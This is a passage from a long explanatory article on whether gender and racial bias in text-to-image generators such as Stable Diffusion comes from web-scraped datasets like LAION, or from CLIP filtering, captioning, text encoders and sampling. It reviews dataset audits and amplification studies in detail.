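# Does bias in AI-generated images come from web-scraped training data? The evidence across diffusion and multimodal models

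## How image generators learn from web pictures and captions, and where bias can enter

A text-to-image generator turns a written description, called a prompt, into a picture. Developers build one by training a neural network on a very large number of captioned pictures, mostly from the web. People now use these generators in marketing, education and design, and researchers have found that they often portray people in stereotyped ways. For example, when a prompt names an occupation but doesn't specify gender, the generator can show people of the same gender almost every time.

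In *Newer Is Not Fairer*, Gupta and Brown (2026) used five neutral phrasings to generate pictures of engineers with four versions of Stable Diffusion, a widely used family of openly released generators. They made 100 pictures per version. DeepFace, a face-analysis program, classified 96 to 97% of the engineers as men. In the United States, women hold 16% of engineering jobs. In *ContextBias*, Kolli, Emami and colleagues (2026) made 66,240 pictures with four generators, placing 92 occupations in related and unrelated settings. They found that changing the setting left demographic cues mostly unchanged.

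"Gender" in this research means the gender a person in a picture appears to have, since a generated person has no gender identity. Most studies count only men and women. Of the 36 papers that Wan, Subramonian and colleagues (2024) reviewed in *Survey of Bias In Text-to-Image Generation*, six went beyond those two categories.

The usual explanation, that image generators learned from the web to depict engineers as men, is plausible. But several other models, each with its own training data, also act on the web pictures and captions before a generator is finished.

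### From a web page to an image-text pair

Each training example is an image-text pair, which consists of a picture and the text that accompanied it on the web. The best-documented pairs come from LAION, a family of public datasets from a non-profit of the same name. Schuhmann, Beaumont and colleagues (2022) describe in *LAION-5B* how they made the largest one. They started from Common Crawl, a public archive whose monthly snapshots each hold about 3 billion web pages. They searched the code of those pages for every image with alt text, the short description that a web author attaches to a picture. Screen readers read alt text aloud for people who cannot see the picture, and search engines use it to index the page. They then downloaded the pictures and dropped pairs with fewer than five characters of text or less than 5 kilobytes of image data.

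Web authors do not write alt text for image generators, and *Who's in and who's out* (2024) notes that a large proportion of websites ignore the accessibility guidelines for it. Betker, Goh and colleagues give real examples in *Improving Image Generation with Better Captions*. A picture of a white bathtub came with the text "now at victorian plumbing.co.uk", and one of a quilt under an iron came with "is he finished...just about!" If the alt text of an engineer's portrait contains only a name and a company, a generator learns nothing from the picture about the word "engineer".

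To remove mismatched pairs, the LAION team used CLIP, a model that OpenAI had trained to place matching pictures and texts close together in one numerical space. CLIP has one encoder for images and another for text. Each produces an embedding, a list of numbers that represents the picture or the text. The filter compares the two lists, a and b, by their cosine similarity:

similarity(a, b) = (a · b) / (|a| |b|)

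The value is 1 when the lists point in the same direction and near 0 when they have nothing in common. Schuhmann and colleagues dropped English pairs below 0.28 and all other pairs below 0.26. This step removed about 90% of 50 billion candidates and left 5.85 billion pairs, 2.32 billion of them in English. For the earlier and smaller *LAION-400M* (2021), its makers chose a cut-off of 0.3 by looking at examples.

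CLIP, the model that selected which one in ten pairs to keep, had itself been trained on web data. OpenAI trained it on about 400 million image-text pairs, which it never released. According to *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning* (2026), OpenAI gathered them by searching for texts that matched one of roughly 500,000 queries and keeping up to 20,000 pairs for each. If CLIP gives a picture of a woman captioned "engineer" a lower score than a picture of a man with the same caption, the filter removes more pictures of women before any generator trains on the data. CLIP also influenced a second selection step for Stable Diffusion, whose training data included LAION's "aesthetic" subset, pictures that an estimator built on CLIP had rated as attractive.

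Duplicate images also affect the balance of the training data, because a picture that occurs fifty times in a dataset counts fifty times in training. *Structured Captions Improve Prompt Adherence in Text-to-Image Models (Re-LAION-Caption 19M)* (2025) cites an estimate of 700 million duplicate images in LAION-5B.

### Captions that a model writes

Many newer generators no longer learn mainly from alt text. Betker and colleagues, at OpenAI, trained a captioning model, ran it over their whole dataset, and trained the generator DALL-E 3 on a mixture of 95% machine-written captions and 5% originals. The new caption for the bathtub picture mentioned the wooden wall, three pendant lights and a potted plant. *Visual Generation in the New Era* (2026), a survey that compares ten technical reports from 2025 and 2026, describes machine captioning as an industry standard. Open projects use it too. The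 dataset *MONET* (2026) offers captions from four models alongside the web original, and *i1* (2026), an open recipe for training a generator, tested five machine-written captions per picture.

In a dataset with rewritten captions, only the pictures are still raw web material. The original text still has some influence, because OpenAI trained its captioner on image-text pairs. Betker and colleagues warned that a captioner's habits, which can be hard to detect, become biases of the generator. They had letter case, punctuation and caption length in mind, but gendered wording could be passed on in the same way. Suppose a captioner writes "an engineer at a building site" for men in hard hats and "a woman in a hard hat" for women. The word "engineer" would then appear almost entirely with pictures of men, even though the pictures had not changed. A captioner that described everyone by clothing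 alone would weaken the word's link to both men and women. Findings about LAION's original captions may therefore not hold for a generator trained on rewritten ones.

### How a generator turns a prompt into a picture

In Stable Diffusion and related models, a text encoder first converts the prompt into numbers, called embeddings. Developers usually take this encoder ready-made and leave it unchanged while they train the rest of the model. Early versions of Stable Diffusion use the text half of CLIP. Other systems use T5, a text-only model, and six of the ten reports in *Visual Generation in the New Era* describe using a model from the Qwen-VL family, which handles both language and images. Smith, Thirugnana Sambandham and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalizing Fairness in Text-to-Image Models*, call the encoder the first entry point for bias, because if its embedding of "doctor" lies close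 to male terms, the generator starts from a male-leaning signal. *LightFair* (2025) reports such a lean in Stable Diffusion's text embeddings.

A diffusion model is a generator that starts from random noise and removes it step by step until an image appears. Its training works in the opposite direction:

1. The training program compresses a picture into a smaller grid of numbers. Stable Diffusion's compressor shrinks each side eightfold.
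2. It mixes a random amount of noise into the grid.
3. The network receives the noisy grid and the caption's embedding, and predicts the noise.
4. The program adjusts the network's weights to make the error smaller, then moves on to other pairs.

In symbols, training minimises the average of

‖ε − ε_θ(x_t, t, c)‖²

where ε is the noise that the program added, x_t the noisy grid at noise level t, c the caption's embedding, and ε_θ the network's prediction. To make a new picture, the program begins with pure noise, subtracts part of the predicted noise, and repeats. Gupta and Brown used 30 such steps. A decoder then expands the grid into pixels. Stable Diffusion 3 and many other recent models use a close relative called flow matching, in which the network learns the direction of a straight path from noise to picture.

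At high noise levels, the grid could still become a picture of a man or a woman. The prediction with the smallest squared error is an average over all training pictures that fit both the caption and the noisy grid. If most pictures with "engineer" in the caption show men, that average is closer to a picture of a man, and the later steps build on it. Different starting noise can still lead to a woman, so a skew can only be seen by comparing many pictures from the same prompt.

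An autoregressive image model works more like a language model. Its developers first train an image tokenizer, which replaces each small region of a picture with an entry from a fixed codebook. The picture becomes a sequence of tokens z₁, z₂, …, z_n, and the model learns the probability of each token given the text x and all the tokens before it:

P(z | x) = P(z₁ | x) · P(z₂ | x, z₁) · … · P(z_n | x, z₁, …, z_(n−1))

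To generate an image, the program draws one token at a time from these probabilities, adding each to the sequence before drawing the next. A decoder then converts the finished sequence of tokens into pixels. In a unified multimodal model, which both reads and produces text and images, one language model handles the words of the prompt and the tokens of the picture as a single sequence. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *On Fairness of Unified Multimodal Large Language Model for Image Generation*, treat the tokenizer and the language model as separate possible sources of bias. Many recent systems combine an autoregressive part that plans the content with a diffusion part that renders it.

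Both methods aim to match the range of pictures that go with a given text. A network that did so perfectly would copy the skew of its training data without adding to it. If 30% of the training pictures for a caption showed women, so would 30% of its output for that caption. The training objective reaches its minimum when the network reproduces the training distribution in this way. Smith and colleagues' explanation for output that is more skewed than the data is therefore hard to accept as it stands. They write that the generator's core network exaggerates skews in order to minimise its training objective. The extra skew needs some further cause, such as an imperfect fit, prompts that differ from the training captions, or a sampling technique like classifier-free guidance, which makes pictures follow the prompt more closely but reduces their variety.

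Diffusion and autoregressive models usually learn from the same kind of web image-caption pairs, and many systems of both types use CLIP or a similar pretrained encoder. When a model of each type produces images of male engineers, the common cause could be the training pairs or an encoder.

### After the main training

Image generators first learn from image-text pairs at full scale, a stage called pretraining. In post-training, developers then tune the model on selected data or preference scores. All ten systems in *Visual Generation in the New Era* go through a bridging stage on a smaller, cleaner collection, then fine-tuning on curated examples, then reinforcement learning, which rewards pictures that score well. The survey warns that variety shrinks towards the most frequent patterns as fine-tuning deepens. For example, if a model shows a woman in one in five pictures of an engineer,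 further fine-tuning could lower that share.

In a finished product, bias can also enter when a language model rewrites the user's prompt before it reaches the generator. A generator trained on long captions does poorly with short prompts, so Betker and colleagues had the language model GPT-4 expand them. Such rewriting is now common. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.0 System Card* (2026) describes a mode that applies reasoning and web search to a basic prompt before producing the final image. If a user types "an engineer", the language model may expand it into a paragraph about one particular person, including a gender the user did not specify. *Aligned but Stereotypical* (2025) found higher average demographic bias in generators that process prompts with a large language model than in those that do not. The two groups also differ in other ways, so the comparison alone does not show that the language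 model causes the higher bias.

Outsiders can inspect very little of this in commercial systems. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* describes the training data as a filtered mix of publicly available internet material, material from partners, and material that users, trainers and researchers provide or generate, but it gives no amounts. For DALL-E 3, OpenAI's *DALL·E 3 System Card* (2023) lists publicly available and licensed sources. Nobody outside the company can count the engineers pictured in either collection, which is why so much research on the origin of bias uses Stable Diffusion and LAION, even though newer systems have moved on from both.

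### The places where a skew can enter

| Place | How male engineers could come from it | Kind of cause |
|---|---|---|
| Pictures | Web pages show more male engineers than female ones | Data |
| Captions | The text names the job for men and the gender for women | Data, or the captioning model |
| Filter | CLIP gives pairs with female engineers lower scores | Another model and its data |
| Text encoder | The embedding of "engineer" lies close to "man" | Another model and its data |
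| Generator's training | The network fits common patterns better than rare ones, or the compressor loses detail in rarer faces | Data and architecture together |
| Sampler | The settings favour the most typical picture | Design |
| Post-training | Selected pictures or preference scores favour one look | A second, smaller set of data, and the tuning method |
| Prompt rewriting | A language model adds "he" or "a man" | Another model and its data |

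The last column shows why it is hard to separate the effects of data from those of architecture. A text encoder is part of the generator, so replacing it changes the architecture. But any bias in the encoder may come from the web text and pictures that another developer used to train it.

### Three baselines for the same picture set

Representational skew is the gap between a group's share in a set of images and a stated baseline. Researchers use three baselines, which can give conflicting results. For example, a hypothetical generator returns 20 women in 100 pictures of engineers. Women are 20% of working engineers in the country concerned, but 30% of the people in the training pictures for "engineer". The output therefore shows no skew relative to the workforce, but under-represents women relative to the training pictures.

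Measured against equal shares, the output is biased: women fall 30 percentage points short of half. Measured against the workforce it is accurate, with a gap of zero. Against the training data it is amplified, since women have lost 10 points on the way from data to output. Bias amplification means just this, a skew in the output that is larger than the skew in the training data for the same concept. Seshadri, Singh and Elazar (2023), in *The Bias Amplification Paradox in Text-to-Image Generation*, who compared Stable Diffusion's engineers (10% women) with LAION's (25%), compute it as

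amplification = |G − 50| − |T − 50|

where G is the percentage of women in the generated pictures and T the percentage in the training pictures. For the invented generator this gives |20 − 50| − |30 − 50| = 10.

Choosing between equal shares and workforce shares means deciding what pictures ought to show. Using workforce shares also requires some practical choices. In American statistics, women make up about 29% of janitors and building cleaners but 89% of maids and housekeeping cleaners. Gupta and Brown needed one number for "cleaner", so they used a weighted average of 46%. They caution that the right figure depends on which kind of cleaner the word brings to mind.

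Comparing a model's output with equal shares or with employment statistics can't show where a skew came from, because the model was trained on neither. Comparing it with the training data can at least narrow the search. In the invented case, the training data are already 20 points away from an even split, so something else must explain the other 10 points of the output's skew. If half the training pictures had shown women, all 30 points would need another explanation.

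Even an exact match between training data and output would not prove that the data caused the bias. If training pictures and generated pictures both contained 20% women, the generator might have copied its data, or it might have followed a text encoder that learned a similar bias from a different part of the web. The encoder's bias would then be a confounder, a factor that varies with the one under study, so that their effects cannot be separated. Comparisons between generators have the same problem. Successive versions of Stable Diffusion, for example, differ in both architecture and training, so a change in how they depict engineers could come from either.

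Researchers could separate the causes by changing the data while keeping the model the same, or changing the model while keeping the data the same, and checking whether the skew changes. Betker and colleagues ran an experiment of the first kind, but to test how captions affect the match between generated pictures and their captions. They trained three identical diffusion models on the same pictures, one with the original captions and two with mostly machine-written ones, each for 500,000 steps and about a billion training images. The machine-written captions improved the match, but they did not report how many of the people in the generated pictures were women. Training runs of that size are expensive, and most research on the origin of bias has had to rely on less direct evidence.

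## What audits find in the web datasets

In a dataset audit, researchers count who appears in a set of pictures and which words accompany them, without examining any image generator. This takes much less computation than training a model. If groups had been evenly represented in every role, that would have ruled out the usual explanation that generators learn their bias from the training data.

LAION-400M contains about 414 million image-text pairs but no labels describing the people in them, so early auditors worked with samples or with the captions alone. Girrbach, Alaniz and colleagues labelled the whole dataset automatically in *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M* (2025). They used a copy from September 2022, when 90.7% of the images were still online.

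### Labelling 200 million people

For gender, the procedure had four steps:

1. An object detector called YOLO11 drew a box around every person it found, 276.8 million boxes in all. The team chose a low confidence cut-off in order to miss few people. One person checked 200 pictures by hand: 82.5% were correct, 10% had a box around something that was not a person, and 7.5% had at least one person without a box.
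2. The team dropped boxes with a side shorter than 30 pixels, because automatic gender labels become unreliable at that size. This left 199.9 million boxes in 107.5 million pictures.
3. Three models that can read images labelled 3 million of the boxes as male, female, mixed or unclear. The team kept 100,000 boxes, 25,000 for each label, almost all of them with a unanimous verdict.
4. Those boxes served to train a smaller classifier, which then labelled the other boxes.

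For race, the team also searched the alt text for country names and ethnic terms, and kept a box for training only if the labels from all three models matched each other and the caption. If the caption said "India", for example, all three models had to label the person South Asian. A third of the candidate boxes for the Black category passed this test, but only 2.7% of those for the Latino category.

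The gender classifier was 97.2% accurate on held-out boxes, but these were easier than average because the models had already agreed on them. On a separate set with human labels, it was 95% accurate. Two people also labelled 648 of the pictures, and neither ever chose "male" where the classifier had chosen "female", or the reverse. The disagreements were about whether a picture was unclear or mixed.

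Race is harder. The usual measure of agreement between two labellers is Cohen's kappa:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

where p_o is the share of pictures on which they agree and p_e the share on which they would agree by chance. A value of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no better than chance. Between the classifier and a person, kappa for race averaged 0.638. Between the two people it was 0.654. The classifier therefore did about as well as a second person would have done, but a better classifier could not improve much on that, because people themselves disagree about what they see. They often disagreed about who looked White, Latino or Middle Eastern.

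In tests, the classifier also marked White people as "unclear" more often than it did people from other groups, so Girrbach and colleagues conclude that the true White share is probably higher than their count.

These errors matter for any later comparison of the data with a generator's output. Suppose that a gender classifier gets a fraction e of men and the same fraction of women wrong. If the true share of women is p, the measured share will be

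p(1 − e) + (1 − p)e

If women are 20% of the engineers in a dataset and 10% of the engineers in a generator's images, a classifier that mislabels 5% of each gender will put the shares at 23% and 14%. Both sets look more balanced than they are, and the difference between them shrinks from ten points to nine. With race, random errors mostly inflate the small groups. If 60% of the people in a dataset are White and the classifier mislabels 3% of them as Latino, it adds 1.8 points to a group whose real share may be only 2%.

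### Who appears in the pictures

Classifiers labeled about 42% of the boxes around people in LAION-400M as men and 35% as women, with the rest mixed or unclear. Men make up 55% of the boxes labeled as either men or women. Only 17% of the pictures with people show both men and women. White people are the largest racial group, at about 28% of boxes, roughly four times the share of Black people, the next largest group. Race is unclear in more than half of the boxes, so White people are a clear majority of those with a racial label. The same classifiers gave a similar result on CC12M, another web-scraped dataset, with a somewhat larger share of White people.

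*Unmasking LAION-5B* (Dominguez-Catena, Paternain and Galar, 2026), a newer audit, examined the version of the dataset that its makers re-released in 2024. The researchers drew a random sample of about a million links, half from the English part and half from the multilingual part, and found 79,902 faces large enough to analyse. They ran two face-analysis programs on the same faces. FairFace classified 57 to 61% as male, depending on the part of the dataset, and DeepFace more than 70%. Both classified between 50 and 60% as White. Both also found a larger male majority in the multilingual part than in the English part.

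The sampling error in this audit is about half a percentage point, but the two programs' results differ by around ten points or more, a gap that a larger sample would not narrow. Gupta and Brown also used DeepFace on their generated images of engineers. If it labels too many faces "male", the true share of men in those images is a little lower than they reported. Comparing training data with output requires the same program for both, and even then the program may err differently on generated faces than on small, blurred web photographs.

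Age and gender are linked in the data too. By FairFace's labels, women are over-represented among people under 30 and men among those over 30. By DeepFace's labels, which generally give higher ages, the dividing line is 40. A generator that copied this dataset would therefore tend to draw young women and older men, even if it drew equal numbers of women and men overall.

*Uncurated Image-Text Datasets* (Garcia, Hirota and colleagues, 2023) examined Google Conceptual Captions, an early web-scraped dataset of 3.3 million image-caption pairs. Three crowd workers labelled the gender, age, skin tone and ethnicity of each of 35,347 people in the images. By majority vote, 63.6% were men, 35.1% were women and 62.5% were White. The workers agreed almost perfectly on gender, with a kappa of 0.89, but much less on ethnicity (0.41) and skin tone (0.24). They marked 42.8% of the women and 21% of the men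 as posing, and 5.1% of the women and 26.9% of the men as doing sport.

| Audit | Pictures | Source of gender labels | Men among those labelled male or female |
|---|---|---|---|
| Girrbach and colleagues | LAION-400M, all boxes above 30 pixels | Trained classifier | 55% |
| Dominguez-Catena and colleagues | LAION-5B re-release, sample of faces | FairFace | 57–61% |
| Dominguez-Catena and colleagues | The same faces | DeepFace | Over 70% |
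| Garcia and colleagues | Google Conceptual Captions, sample of people | Crowd workers | 64% |

All of these counts show a surplus in the same direction, though its size depends on the dataset, the labeller and how large a person must appear in an image to be counted.

Male and light-skinned majorities appear to be at least as large in MSCOCO, an older dataset whose captions people wrote by hand, as in the web-scraped Conceptual Captions. This is evidence against blaming the imbalance on a lack of curation. Garcia and colleagues compared the two datasets and concluded that Conceptual Captions was more unbalanced, with a gap between men and women of 28.5 points against 23.7 in MSCOCO. But almost 30% of the people in MSCOCO had no gender label, which makes its gap look smaller. Among people with a label, men are 67% in MSCOCO and 64% in Conceptual Captions. The same calculation also reverses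 the order for skin tone: 88% of people in MSCOCO have lighter skin, compared with 84% in Conceptual Captions.

### The words that accompany different groups

Image generators learn from pairs of images and captions, so the captions matter as much as how many people from each group the images show. The first audit of LAION-400M, *Multimodal datasets* by Birhane, Prabhu and Kahembwe (2021), came out within weeks of the dataset. They typed ordinary words into the dataset's search page and got pornography for terms such as "Latina", "aunty" and "Nigerian". The search page used CLIP, which could have caused these results, so they also searched the captions directly. Of 34,516 captions with the word "Desi", a term for people of South Asian origin, 34% had a sexual term in the caption or the web address. The figure was 28% for "Latina" and 16% for "nun".

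Those percentages may be too high. The list of sexual terms included "hot" and "adult", and if the search matched parts of words, every "photo" would have counted as "hot". LAION's own filter had rated most of the "Desi" matches as unlikely to be explicit. Birhane and her co-authors took this as a sign that the filter was unreliable, but an overcount would also explain it. The explicit pictures they found by searching are not in doubt.

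*Into the LAION's Den* (Birhane, Prabhu and colleagues, 2023) tested whether a larger dataset was cleaner. The team ran a hate-speech classifier over 3.2 million captions from LAION-400M and 12.8 million from the English part of LAION-5B. The classifier flagged 0.298% of the captions from the smaller dataset and 0.344% from the larger. The difference is statistically significant, but size may not be the cause. The team notes that LAION also used a lower CLIP cut-off for the larger dataset, which let in image-caption pairs that match less well.

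Girrbach and colleagues could connect words with the people in the pictures. They took 63 words related to crime, found every picture with one of them in its alt text, and left out pictures with mixed or unclear people. For each group they then calculated the relative change

Δ = (share among crime-word pictures − share overall) / share overall

A group with 4% of all pictures and 12% of the crime-word pictures has a Δ of 2, or +200%. Δ was +57% for men, which would raise a share of 54%, for example, to 85%. It was +206% for people perceived as Middle Eastern, +51% for Black people, and between +13% and +20% for Latino, Southeast Asian and South Asian people. White and East Asian people were each 22% less common than expected. Because Δ is relative, a small group can have a very large value based on few pictures, and the 22% drop for White people involves far more pictures than its size suggests.

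A caption can contain a crime word without describing the person pictured as a criminal. The list includes "terrorist" and "thug", but also "arrest", "prosecution" and "warrant", which could just as well appear with a photo of a police officer or a lawyer. A model trained on these image-caption pairs would still learn to associate the people pictured with crime words.

The figure for Middle Eastern people may also overstate their link with crime words. The race classifier learned the Middle Eastern category from pictures whose captions mentioned countries such as Iraq and Syria. If many of those were news photographs from wars, the classifier may have learned to associate uniforms or weapons with Middle Eastern appearance. It would then put more people from violent scenes in that group, which would inflate the figure. The classifier's agreement with human labellers on 648 pictures makes a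 large effect of this kind less likely, but that comparison didn't test for it.

Captions also differ in tone. Among non-neutral captions, 33% of those for pictures of men were negative, compared with 21% for women and 40% for Middle Eastern people. Hate speech, however, was more common with pictures of women than with pictures of men. The hate-speech classifier was trained mainly on attacks on women and immigrants, so it may be better at detecting those.

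Facial expressions show a similar split. Dominguez-Catena and colleagues measured it with a score from −1 to 1, where 0 means no association and 1 means that two labels overlap as much as possible. Men and anger scored 0.42, and women and happiness scored 0.19. However, the expressions were labeled by a classifier that was trained on web pictures of faces and is right only about two times in three. If it tends to label men's neutral faces as angry, part of the association comes from the classifier.

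### Whom the filters remove

A skew in LAION could come from the web or from how its makers filtered the data. To tell these apart, auditors need the image-text pairs that a filter removed. DataComp, an academic benchmark for building datasets, has a public pool of pairs not yet filtered with CLIP. For *Who's in and who's out*, Rachel Hong and her colleagues applied CLIP to 12.8 million of these pairs and kept the best-matching 30%, as DataComp's makers had done.

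They then ran a commercial face-analysis program on a sample and looked at about 11,000 pictures with exactly one face. Men outnumbered women by 42.1% before filtering and by 63.9% afterwards, so women's share fell from about 41% to 38%. The CLIP filter thus made an existing skew worse, which the team calls exclusion amplification, but most of the skew was there before filtering.

Among people under 20, girls and young women were more numerous than boys and young men and passed the filter more often. Above that age, men had the advantage. Captions with words such as "gay", "lesbian" and "transgender" failed more often than captions with other identity words. English captions passed 48% of the time, compared with 30% overall, as expected from a CLIP model trained on English text. Racial minorities did not consistently fail more often than White people. By one method, pictures of Asian people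 were the most likely to fail, followed by those of White, Latino and Black people.

The team also found that captions with "technology" or "career" passed the CLIP filter more often when they also contained a word for men than when they contained a word for women. Captions with "queen" or "girl" showed the opposite pattern. These results fit the worry that CLIP filters out images of female engineers, but they are only a correlation, since captions about men and technology may come from websites that write better alt text.

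LAION's aesthetic filter seems to have the opposite effect. *The Algorithmic Gaze of Image Quality Assessment* (Taylor, Agnew and colleagues, 2026) compared images that scored at least 6.5 with the much larger set that scored at least 4.5. Captions that mentioned women were more common in the higher-scoring set than chance would predict, and captions that mentioned men were less common. In that set, "woman" or "women" appeared in 15,706 captions, "transgender" in 9 and "non-binary" in none. The filter was trained mostly on ratings by English-speaking photographers and Western AI enthusiasts.

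These findings don't show that the two filters cancel out, because one result comes from faces and the other from captions, and the two can disagree. In the DataComp pool, 61% of captions with "woman" or "women" passed the CLIP filter, twice the overall rate, even though pictures of women passed less often than pictures of men. A caption that mentions a woman probably describes its picture better than average. Selecting more pictures of women for their beauty would also add few pictures of female engineers.

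### Missing pictures and closed datasets

In December 2023, Stanford researchers reported that LAION-5B, which links to images on other websites, included links to images of child sexual abuse. LAION (2023) responded that its datasets hold no images and that it had applied its own filters. It took the dataset down immediately and released a cleaned version eight months later, according to ABC News' *Child abuse images removed from AI image-generator training source, researchers say*. The Decoder reported that LAION had removed 2,236 links with the help of child-protection organisations, and that the new version, Re-LAION-5B, contains 5.5 billion pairs.

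Removing a couple of thousand links cannot have changed the demographic make-up of billions of pictures, but dead links might have. Dominguez-Catena and colleagues tried a million links, and only 46% still produced a picture. If news photographs disappear faster than stock photographs, for example, a recent audit describes a different mix of people from the one that Stable Diffusion learned from in 2022. Nobody can measure that loss without an old copy of the pictures. The labels for LAION-400M come from an old copy and could help, but Girrbach and colleagues release the gender and race labels only on request, because they could be misused for surveillance.

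Newer generators often have no public training data to audit. Taylor and colleagues note that even Stable Diffusion's developer describes the data for version 3.5 only as a wide variety of synthetic and filtered public data. The open dataset *MONET* includes an audit of about 5 million of its images. A vision-language model had to list the visible evidence before choosing a label, and to answer "unknown" when there was too little evidence. The audit found that European and North American settings also dominate *MONET*, largely because it draws on older web collections.

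### Why a count cannot show learning

The gender balance of a whole dataset is a poor guide to the balance for any single word. Men are 55% of the people with a gender label in LAION-400M, a surplus far too small to account for a generator that draws 96% male engineers. A model learns about engineers from the pictures whose captions mention them, and the balance in those pictures can be very different. Seshadri and colleagues counted 25% women in LAION's pictures of engineers.

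Even a count for the right word doesn't establish what caused a model's bias. Girrbach and colleagues write that the surplus of men in the data explains why CLIP models treat men as the default. That may well be true, but the count would be the same if the surplus had not affected the model. The audits establish that the datasets contain a skew a model could learn. To find out whether a model did learn it, researchers have to compare the dataset with the model's behaviour. Girrbach's team went on to do this, and used their counts to predict 60 to 70% of the variation in gender bias across words.

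## Comparing Stable Diffusion's images with its training data

Most research that compares a generator's output with its training data uses early versions of Stable Diffusion. Researchers choose an occupation and compare the share of women in its training pictures with the share in a few hundred generated images of the same occupation. It is hard to decide which training pictures belong to an occupation because LAION, the training dataset, has no occupation labels. Different ways of selecting pictures of engineers, for example, produce different shares of women.

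### Choosing training pictures by their appearance

In *Fair Diffusion*, Friedrich, Schramowski and colleagues (2023) used CLIP to choose pictures from the English part of LAION-5B. They compared the embedding of a prompt such as "A photo of the face of a firefighter" with that of each picture, and kept every picture with a similarity above 0.27. For 150 occupations, this produced 1.83 million pictures of people with recognisable faces. They then gave the same prompts to Stable Diffusion 1.5, made 250 pictures per occupation, and ran the face-analysis program FairFace on both sets.

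Women were the majority in the LAION training pictures for 64 occupations and men for 86. An average over all 150 would have looked balanced because the two groups cancel out, so the team examined them separately. In both groups, the median for the generated pictures was further from an even split than for the training pictures. The skew grew for 56% of occupations, stayed within 4 percentage points for 22%, and shrank for 22%. Coaches were about equally skewed in the training and generated pictures, while designers were less skewed in the generated ones. Teachers were almost evenly split in the training pictures but not in the generated ones.

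Some of this variation is chance. The standard error of a share p measured on n pictures is

√(p(1 − p) / n)

With 250 pictures and 20% women, the standard error is 2.5 points. Even a generator that matched the share of women in its training data would, by chance, fall outside the 4-point band for about one occupation in nine. But except in occupations close to an even split, chance would shrink the skew as often as it enlarged it, so it can't explain 84 increases and only 33 decreases.

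Using CLIP to choose the training pictures is a more serious problem. If CLIP associates firefighters with men, pictures of male firefighters would pass the threshold more easily. The training data would then look more skewed than they are, and Stable Diffusion would appear to amplify the skew less than it does. Friedrich and colleagues set a low threshold to reduce this risk.

Their method also ignores captions, so it counts a photo of a firefighter even if the caption never mentions the job. For the job "dishwasher", the search mainly found kitchen appliances.

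### Choosing them by caption

Seshadri and colleagues instead searched LAION's English captions for mentions of 62 occupations and drew 500 matching pictures at random for each. Stable Diffusion 1.4 and 1.5 then generated 500 pictures for each occupation with each of four prompts: a photo of the person's face, a portrait photo, a photo of the person smiling, and a photo of the person at work. The team kept only pictures with exactly one face and used CLIP to label gender, discarding any label with a probability below 0.9. Seven people checked 200 of the pictures, and 98% of CLIP's labels matched the majority view.

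Stable Diffusion 1.4 had an average amplification of 12.57 points across occupations and prompts, using the formula given earlier, A = |G − 50| − |T − 50|. By this measure, its images were considerably more skewed than its training data.

The team's example of engineers shows what is wrong with this comparison. It divides the training pictures according to whether the caption reveals the person's gender:

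| Training pictures of engineers | Women in training (T) | Women in output (G) | Amplification (A) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All captions | 25% | 10% | 40 − 25 = 15 |
| Captions that state gender | 40% | 10% | 40 − 10 = 30 |
| Captions that do not | 10% | 10% | 40 − 40 = 0 |

The overall figure is 25% if half of the captions state gender, since (40 + 10) / 2 = 25. The prompt "A photo of the face of an engineer" does not state gender, so the last row is the closest match. In that row, the share of women is the same in the generated images as in the training data, so there is no amplification.

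The example uses round numbers. In the detailed results, women were 20.6% of the sampled engineers and 0 to 2.6% of those Stable Diffusion 1.4 generated, depending on the prompt, an amplification of 18 to 21 percentage points. If women were 10% of the engineers in captions without gender information, as in the example, 7 to 10 points would remain. The captions might therefore explain about half of the amplification for engineers.

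### Why captions mention the rarer gender

People tend to mention what a reader would not assume, so a web author may call a woman who repairs cars a "female mechanic" but a man who does so a "mechanic". Seshadri and colleagues found at least one gender word, pronoun or first name in 59.5% of captions on average. Among mechanics, the captions indicated gender for 68% of the women and 30% of the men. Across occupations, captions tended to indicate women's gender less often where women were more common (correlation −0.46).

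Women were 17.6% of the mechanics in the sample, so 1,000 training pictures of mechanics would show 176 women and 824 men. Removing the pictures whose captions state gender would leave 56 of the women (32%) and 577 of the men (70%), reducing women's share to 8.9%. When asked for a mechanic's face, Stable Diffusion 1.4 drew women 1.6% of the time. This is an amplification of 16 percentage points compared with all the training pictures, but only about 7 compared with those whose captions don't state gender.

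A generator that had learned its training data perfectly would draw women for "female mechanic" and mostly men for "mechanic", because those are the pictures that accompany each phrase. A user who never adds "female" would rarely get images of women, even though the dataset contains them.

### Making captions and prompts more alike

Captions differ from prompts in more ways than gender. Some captions containing "president" referred to the heads of a business association and of India's cricket board, while the generator usually drew a national leader. Some containing "teacher" referred to percussion and guitar teachers, while the generator usually drew someone in a classroom.

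To reduce these differences, Seshadri and colleagues used Sentence-BERT, a sentence-embedding model, to choose the 500 captions closest to each prompt. The average cosine similarity between captions and prompts rose from 0.385 to 0.704. They also combined this method with removing captions that state gender.

| Training captions used for comparison | Amplification, Stable Diffusion 1.4 | Amplification, Stable Diffusion 1.5 |
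|---|---|---|
| All that mention the occupation | 12.57 | 12.07 |
| Those that do not state gender | 8.66 | 7.97 |
| Those most similar to the prompt | 6.76 | 6.01 |
| Most similar, and gender not stated | 4.35 | 3.59 |

These rows compare the same generated images with different selections of training images, and changing the selection removed about two thirds of the apparent amplification.

The remainder varied by prompt. For Stable Diffusion 1.4, it was 1.11 points with the prompt for a face and 8.72 points with the prompt for a portrait. The remainder was statistically indistinguishable from zero for the face and smiling prompts, but not for the other two.

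Small changes in prompt wording can determine whether a model amplifies or reduces the gender imbalance in its training data for the same occupation. Women were 27.6% of the lawyers in the training sample. They were 8% of the lawyers Stable Diffusion 1.4 generated for "A portrait photo of a lawyer" and 47.7% for "A photo of a lawyer at work". The first prompt amplified the imbalance by 19.6 points, and the second reduced it by 20.1. *How I Met Your Bias* (2025), which also studied lawyers, describes a LAION baseline as hard to estimate because training captions and prompts differ.

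The matching method could introduce an error. If Sentence-BERT places captions about male engineers closer to the word "engineer", the matched training pictures will show more men, making the measured amplification too small. The team acknowledged that such biases are possible. They avoided using CLIP for this step because Stable Diffusion's text encoder comes from CLIP.

### Using training captions as prompts

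Prompts match the training data most closely when they are the training captions themselves. Seshadri and colleagues generated ten images from each of the captions they had originally sampled, and average amplification fell to 0.68 points.

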